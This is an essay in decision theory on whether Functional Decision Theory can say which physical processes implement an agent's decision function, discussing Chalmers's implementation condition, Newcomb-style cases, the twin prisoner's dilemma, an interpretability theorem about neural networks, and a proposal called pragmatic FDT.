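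FDT may not need the extra requirement. If a decision function is just a function from situations to choices, as Kocurek assumes, hidden intermediate steps don't matter. The simpler requirement that outputs respond correctly to inputs already excludes the rock. It almost certainly excludes the economy too, because the economy would also have to respond as the agent's function does in other situations.

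### Both calculators pass

Chalmers's condition doesn't settle which function the foreign calculator computes. The calculator reverses the usual sign for every sum anyone could type, so it meets the condition whichever way we read the minus sign. The twin's brain likewise meets it whether his high voltage means "cooperate" or "defect". To handle MacAskill's example, we would need further restrictions on how we map inputs and outputs. Chalmers mentions that there will generally be such restrictions, but he doesn't develop them. Shagrir argues more generally that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time.

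The condition does improve the generous rule for sameness, however. Suppose a process counts as an instance of the agent if some fixed recoding makes it match her decision function in every situation that the function covers, including those that don't arise. The twin then counts under both readings, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. The economy doesn't count, so she holds its probability of growth, g, fixed. Growth then adds 10g to both values, so she still cooperates. The reason for the rule comes from the theory of computation and doesn't depend on the prisoner's dilemma, so the rule is a serious candidate for the intermediate rule that FDT needs.

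One difficulty is that the rule is all or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time presumably doesn't match the agent in every situation. If the rule requires a perfect match, the predictor's model isn't an instance, and FDT recommends two-boxing. If a 95% match is enough, the model is an instance, and FDT recommends one-boxing. Chalmers's account gives no threshold for imperfect matches. EDT doesn't need one, because it uses the 99% figure directly in its calculation.

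The rule also depends on how many situations the function covers. If it covers only the present dilemma, it has a single output, and a lamp that stays on would match it under a suitable recoding. If it covers every situation a person could meet, a slight difference in temperament would stop the twin from counting as an implementation. FDT needs a function that covers a range between these two. This is a problem of grain in the agent's function rather than in her options.

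Using a wide range of situations does solve a puzzle from the 2026 online debate. Suppose a man is psychologically identical to the agent until they enter their rooms, and then he defects. She gets 0 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so it seems she should defect. But if she defects, they have behaved alike, which suggests that they compute the same function and that she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they have behaved differently, which suggests that they compute different functions and that she should have defected.

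The puzzle arises only if we judge sameness by what the two agents do on this occasion. The wider rule compares their responses across the relevant situations. If they respond alike in those situations, she will defect too, and neither is choosing as FDT recommends. If they respond differently, FDT recommends that she defect.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they try to find out which algorithm a neural network runs. To test a proposed algorithm, they run the network on one input, replace some of the numbers it computes between input and output with the corresponding numbers from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network ran that algorithm. This is a causal test in the spirit of Chalmers's condition, since it puts the network into states it wouldn't otherwise have been in.

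Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under five assumptions, some mapping will make any network pass this test for any algorithm:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that they could appear one after another in a list, even an endless one.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network loses no information about them.
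- In every layer, some state would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The mapping can scramble a whole layer in any reversible way before matching parts of the layer to steps of the algorithm. Chalmers had already warned that requiring a system to have parts restricts little if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can define those parts. His rule about separate regions would block the scrambling, but he admits that it may be too strict, because computers often move data between physical locations.

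The last assumption limits what the theorem means for FDT. The theorem covers only algorithms that produce the same outputs as the network, so it leaves open only how the network computes its outputs. On the plain reading of a decision function, this adds no new indeterminacy. It matters more if FDT's supporters want to say that a predictor follows a similar procedure, because a causal test with unrestricted mappings couldn't distinguish one procedure from another.

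The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that notes the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a sufficiently complex mapping, even untrained models with random settings matched the algorithm perfectly. When the mapping could only rotate or reflect a layer, only the fully trained model matched it almost perfectly.

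A flexible mapping can apparently perform computation that the network doesn't. But such mappings did not always work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, it performed badly. They suggest that success on new cases should play a crucial part in such analyses. FDT could adopt the same standard and count a predictor's model as an instance only if a mapping chosen in advance keeps working on new cases. This would exclude mappings that only fit past cases, but the foreign calculator would still pass under both readings of its minus sign.

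### What the agent's output is evidence about

A commenter in the 2026 debate proposed an evidential test for which implementations count, under which two processes run the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps someone work out the output of the other. A person who sees the ordinary calculator show 54,173,879 for 7,919 × 6,841 can infer that the foreign one shows −54,173,879 without doing the multiplication. The commenter admitted that the test works only for calculations hard enough that the inference saves effort. But an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know her own output yet, so she can use the test to find instances of herself. She supposes that her output is "one-box" and sees what she can infer about the prediction, whatever language the simulation answers in.

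This limit passes the relabelling test for the same reason EDT does. It also excludes a fair random bit whose label we choose afterwards to match her choice.

But the critic of FDT whose post started the debate had already argued that relying on evidence in this way turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. An updateless agent ranks policies by the credences she had before her observations. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the money in it. An ordinary EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000.

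An updateless agent considers the policy of taking only the million-dollar box if she sees the million in it, and both boxes if she doesn't. This policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both is worth $11,000, as in the original problem. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million, as FDT also recommends.

The two theories disagree about common causes. In one of the critic's examples, the predictor checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing instead of studying the agent's reasoning. Suppose that 95% of two-boxers and 5% of one-boxers have the gene, and that the predictor fills the opaque box only for people without it. If the agent treats her function's output as evidence about the gene, one-boxing is worth 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000. But FDT is supposed to hold the gene fixed, and then two-boxing is better by 1,000.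 The smoking lesion works in the same way, so an agent who follows the evidential limit would abstain from smoking.

FDT's supporters could try counting only evidence about other algorithms, since a gene or a lesion isn't an algorithm. The critic replies with a case in which an algorithm checks whether a woman has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so she abstains again, even though the algorithm doesn't model her reasoning.

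A supporter might answer that statistics about other smokers don't apply to someone who smokes because her decision theory recommends it. This is close to Eells's tickle defence, and it fails if the lesion influences which decision function she has, because learning the function's output then still gives her evidence about the lesion.

### A proof about the twin

The commenter also offered a version that doesn't rely on statistics. An agent and her twin are computer programs, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. The agent is written in C, and her twin is a translation of her code into an imaginary language called c, which is the same as C except that capital and small letters swap roles.

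She supposes that her program cooperates in the red room when the twin is in the blue one. Some series of computational steps must lead to that output. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the steps are still valid, so the program also cooperates in the blue room when the twin is in the red one. Translating a program from C to c never changes its behaviour, so the twin cooperates too. By the same reasoning, he defects if she does. She gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so she cooperates.

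This version avoids the critic's examples as he stated them. An agent can't prove that she lacks a gene from the fact that most one-boxers lack it, so she holds the gene fixed and takes both boxes. She can also smoke, even if another algorithm checks for the lesion, as long as the lesion makes smoking more likely but not certain.

Suppose instead that, by a law of biology with no exceptions, everyone with the gene takes two boxes and everyone without it takes one. If the agent may use this law as a premise, she can deduce from "I take one box" that she lacks the gene. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000, so she one-boxes. To preserve FDT's usual advice, she would have to leave out the biological law but keep the premise that her twin's machine runs a translation of her program. Both are claims about the physical world, so a defender of FDT needs a reason to treat them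 differently. That reason would be very nearly the distinction between predictors and lesions that FDT was meant to explain.

The premise about the twin's machine is less of a problem than one might expect, because the agent can state it in any code she uses consistently, much as an EDT agent can.

The proof-based version replaces a vague judgement of similarity with exact proof, but only for a small class of twins. If the twin's program differs from hers by more than a translation, she may be unable to prove anything about its output, however reliably the two agree. Another problem is that at most one of her suppositions about her own output is true, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If she could prove that she will defect, she could therefore also prove that cooperating would earn her a billion dollars. To avoid this, the proof-based version needs a rule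 about which deductions to ignore.

### The agent's own model

Demski's remark that Bayesians already accept deep indeterminacy in probabilities suggests another approach. The dependence graph could be part of the agent's own model of the world, as her credences are, and she could revise it as she learns more. FDT might then not need external facts about which processes depend on her function.

This helps if the graph contains claims she can test, such as "The twin presses the round button whenever I do", which she can be more or less confident of. But the critic's main complaint is about the case where her function gives an output it mathematically can't give. He sees no fact about whether the predictor's different algorithm would also have changed. If he is right, putting the answer in her model doesn't make it correct or incorrect. Two agents with the same evidence could draw different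 graphs and one-box or two-box accordingly, without disagreeing about anything either could observe.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel develop a formal theory in which the agent's hypotheses cover computations and physical states together. Given such a hypothesis, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. The agent no longer chooses a mapping for each object, but the result still depends on her initial hypothesis.

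### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, a decision theorist who had joined the online debate proposed a less formal theory, which he called pragmatic FDT. It doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same, and it avoids counterfactuals about mathematics. The agent looks for a translation φ between her own decision process and some process in the world. If f is her function and g is the other process's function, φ is an isomorphism when

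g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that it covers. In other words, translating her input and letting the other process respond gives the same result as letting her respond and then translating her output.

For the two calculators, φ leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the answer. The ordinary calculator gives 5 for 2 + 3, and φ turns this into −5, which is what the foreign calculator shows. The agent can use this relation without deciding what the minus sign means.

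She makes her choice in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility, which is her baseline.
2. She searches for translations that are probably correct, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, testing many inputs and checking a predictor's record.
3. For each translation, she finds the input-output rule that would be best for her if choosing it also set the matching rule in the other process. She weights this result by the probability that the translation is correct, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
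4. She adopts the best rule if it beats the baseline, and follows CDT if none does.

Suppose she is playing against her twin and gives probability p to a translation on which they always match. If CDT's calculation otherwise assumes that he will defect, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3p, so she cooperates when p is above 1/3.

The definition has a flaw, though, if she starts out thinking her twin is more likely to cooperate. Suppose CDT's calculation gives him a 60% chance of cooperating. The baseline is then 4 × 0.6 + 1 = 3.4. Even if she is certain that they will match, cooperating is worth only 3, less than the baseline, so she defects and they get 1 each. The baseline includes the chance of defecting against a cooperator, which she knows is impossible if the translation is correct. This can be fixed by evaluating defection the same way as cooperation. At p = 1, cooperating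 is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so she cooperates.

With that correction, pragmatic FDT handles the calculators. MacAskill's objection made it hard to see what a credence that the simulation implements the agent's function could be about. In pragmatic FDT, it is a credence that a particular translation will correctly predict how a physical process responds, which is either true or false. Relabeling the twin's voltage changes φ but not the prediction about his button.

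The proposal is less clear about what to exclude. Its proponent says that nobody has found a usable isomorphism between a brain and the US economy, which is a good reason to ignore the economy in practice. If someone did find one and it survived testing, the agent would have to take the economy into account. He also says that the agent can't validate a translation between her decision and her gene, because she would need to see the gene change with the decision. But a translation can be partial, and one of his examples is two negotiators from the same culture who respond alike to a low offer. Their culture is a common cause of their responses, just as a gene might be.

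The two cases seem to differ in that negotiators respond to inputs. Both may accept a higher offer, whereas the agent's gene stays the same whether the transparent box holds $1,000 or $10. A translation that covers several inputs can therefore include the other negotiator and exclude the gene. Requiring a translation to cover several inputs is a smaller-scale version of Chalmers's condition. The definition does not exclude the gene if the translation covers only one input, and how many inputs to include remains a matter of judgement.

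Pragmatic FDT's recommendations also depend on the agent's ability to find translations, and its proponent accepts this. EDT's recommendations similarly depend on the agent's priors. On this reading, FDT is indeterminate in roughly the same way as EDT, because both depend on predictions about physical behaviour for which evidence may be scarce. But this reading requires abandoning the idea that subjunctive dependence is simply a matter of two systems computing the same function.

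### Agents as algorithms

All these limits are meant to specify which processes count as instances of the agent's algorithm. Another online writer on decision theory argues that this isn't really a question about how to choose. In his view, FDT differs from CDT only in being updateless and in taking the agent to be an algorithm instead of a particular physical thing. He bases this on a grid proposed by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which classifies decision theories by three independent binary choices, giving eight possible theories.

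| Dependence | What the agent is | Updates on observations | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | a physical thing | CDT | updateless CDT |
| Causal | an algorithm | timeless decision theory | FDT |
| Evidential | a physical thing | EDT | updateless EDT |
| Evidential | an algorithm | algorithmic EDT | updateless algorithmic EDT |

Updating makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so CDT and FDT disagree there only because FDT treats the twin as the same agent. The writer concludes that it is a mistake to say FDT does better than CDT in this problem, because if the person in the other room is also you, you face a different problem from someone playing against another person.

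To support this, he invents "genetic decision theory", on which an agent is her genetic material. Identical twins are then a single agent, so they cooperate and get 3 each, while twins who follow CDT get 1 each. But nobody would take the higher payoff as evidence that people are their genes.

One commenter objected that genetic decision theory would do badly against a genetic twin with a different decision theory. The agent would cooperate, her twin would defect, and she would get 0. Another said that the theory is inaccurate because identical twins sometimes choose differently. If they match only 60% of the time, cooperating earns 1.8 on average, not the 3 that the theory predicts. The writer agreed that the genetic conception is bad, but argued that we should reject it because it is inaccurate. He said we should also judge the algorithmic conception on its merits, not by the payoffs of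 agents who hold it.

Predictive accuracy can refute the genetic conception, but it can't establish the algorithmic one. An agent can predict that an exact copy will press the same button whether the agent follows CDT, EDT or FDT. The theories differ over whether the copy's press is part of what the agent does, and no record of button presses could settle that.

In online discussions, one defender of the algorithmic conception argues that an agent has a finite memory, so an infinite universe would very probably contain exact copies of her. Nothing would be special about the one here, so she should think of herself as a type of program rather than a single run of it. An opponent replies that even exact physical similarity doesn't make two things one and the same. He adds that decision theorists who appeal to the algorithmic conception often rely on copies that don't physically exist.

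Another critic says that algorithms are mathematical objects, so they can't cause anything, and that a theory of rational choice should be about physical systems. FDT's supporters can answer that the physical systems are the causes and the algorithm only determines which of them belong to the agent. But that answer brings back the question of which systems run the algorithm.

If the writer's classification is right, MacAskill's objection is aimed at a conception of the agent that any decision theory could adopt or refuse. The counter-charge might seem to benefit, since a causal theorist who accepts the algorithmic conception takes on FDT's problem. However, the conception does less harm to EDT. Suppose that the agent and the twin's brain always match, that sameness is strict, and that nobody is unsure which person she is:

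| Dependence | The agent is a physical thing | The agent is an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | defects under both readings of the twin's voltages | cooperates under one reading and defects under the other |
| Evidential | cooperates under both readings | cooperates under both readings |

Thinking of herself as an algorithm doesn't change an evidential theorist's evidence about which button her twin will press. Even if a new reading of his voltages implies that he doesn't implement her algorithm, he will still press the button that she presses. So the trouble in this problem comes from combining the algorithmic conception with causal dependence, the combination that defines FDT.

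This mostly concedes the asymmetry between FDT and its rivals. A causal theorist needs some conception of the agent, and the scanner example shows that even a physical one can fail to settle where the act occurs. But she can reject the algorithmic conception and keep CDT. A supporter of FDT who rejects it is left with updateless CDT, which recommends defecting against the twin. She could switch to EDT, which recommends cooperating, but in its simplest form EDT recommends not smoking in the lesion case. FDT's founders wanted a theory that recommends both cooperating and smoking, and FDT does so by counting the twin, but not the lesion, as running the agent's algorithm.
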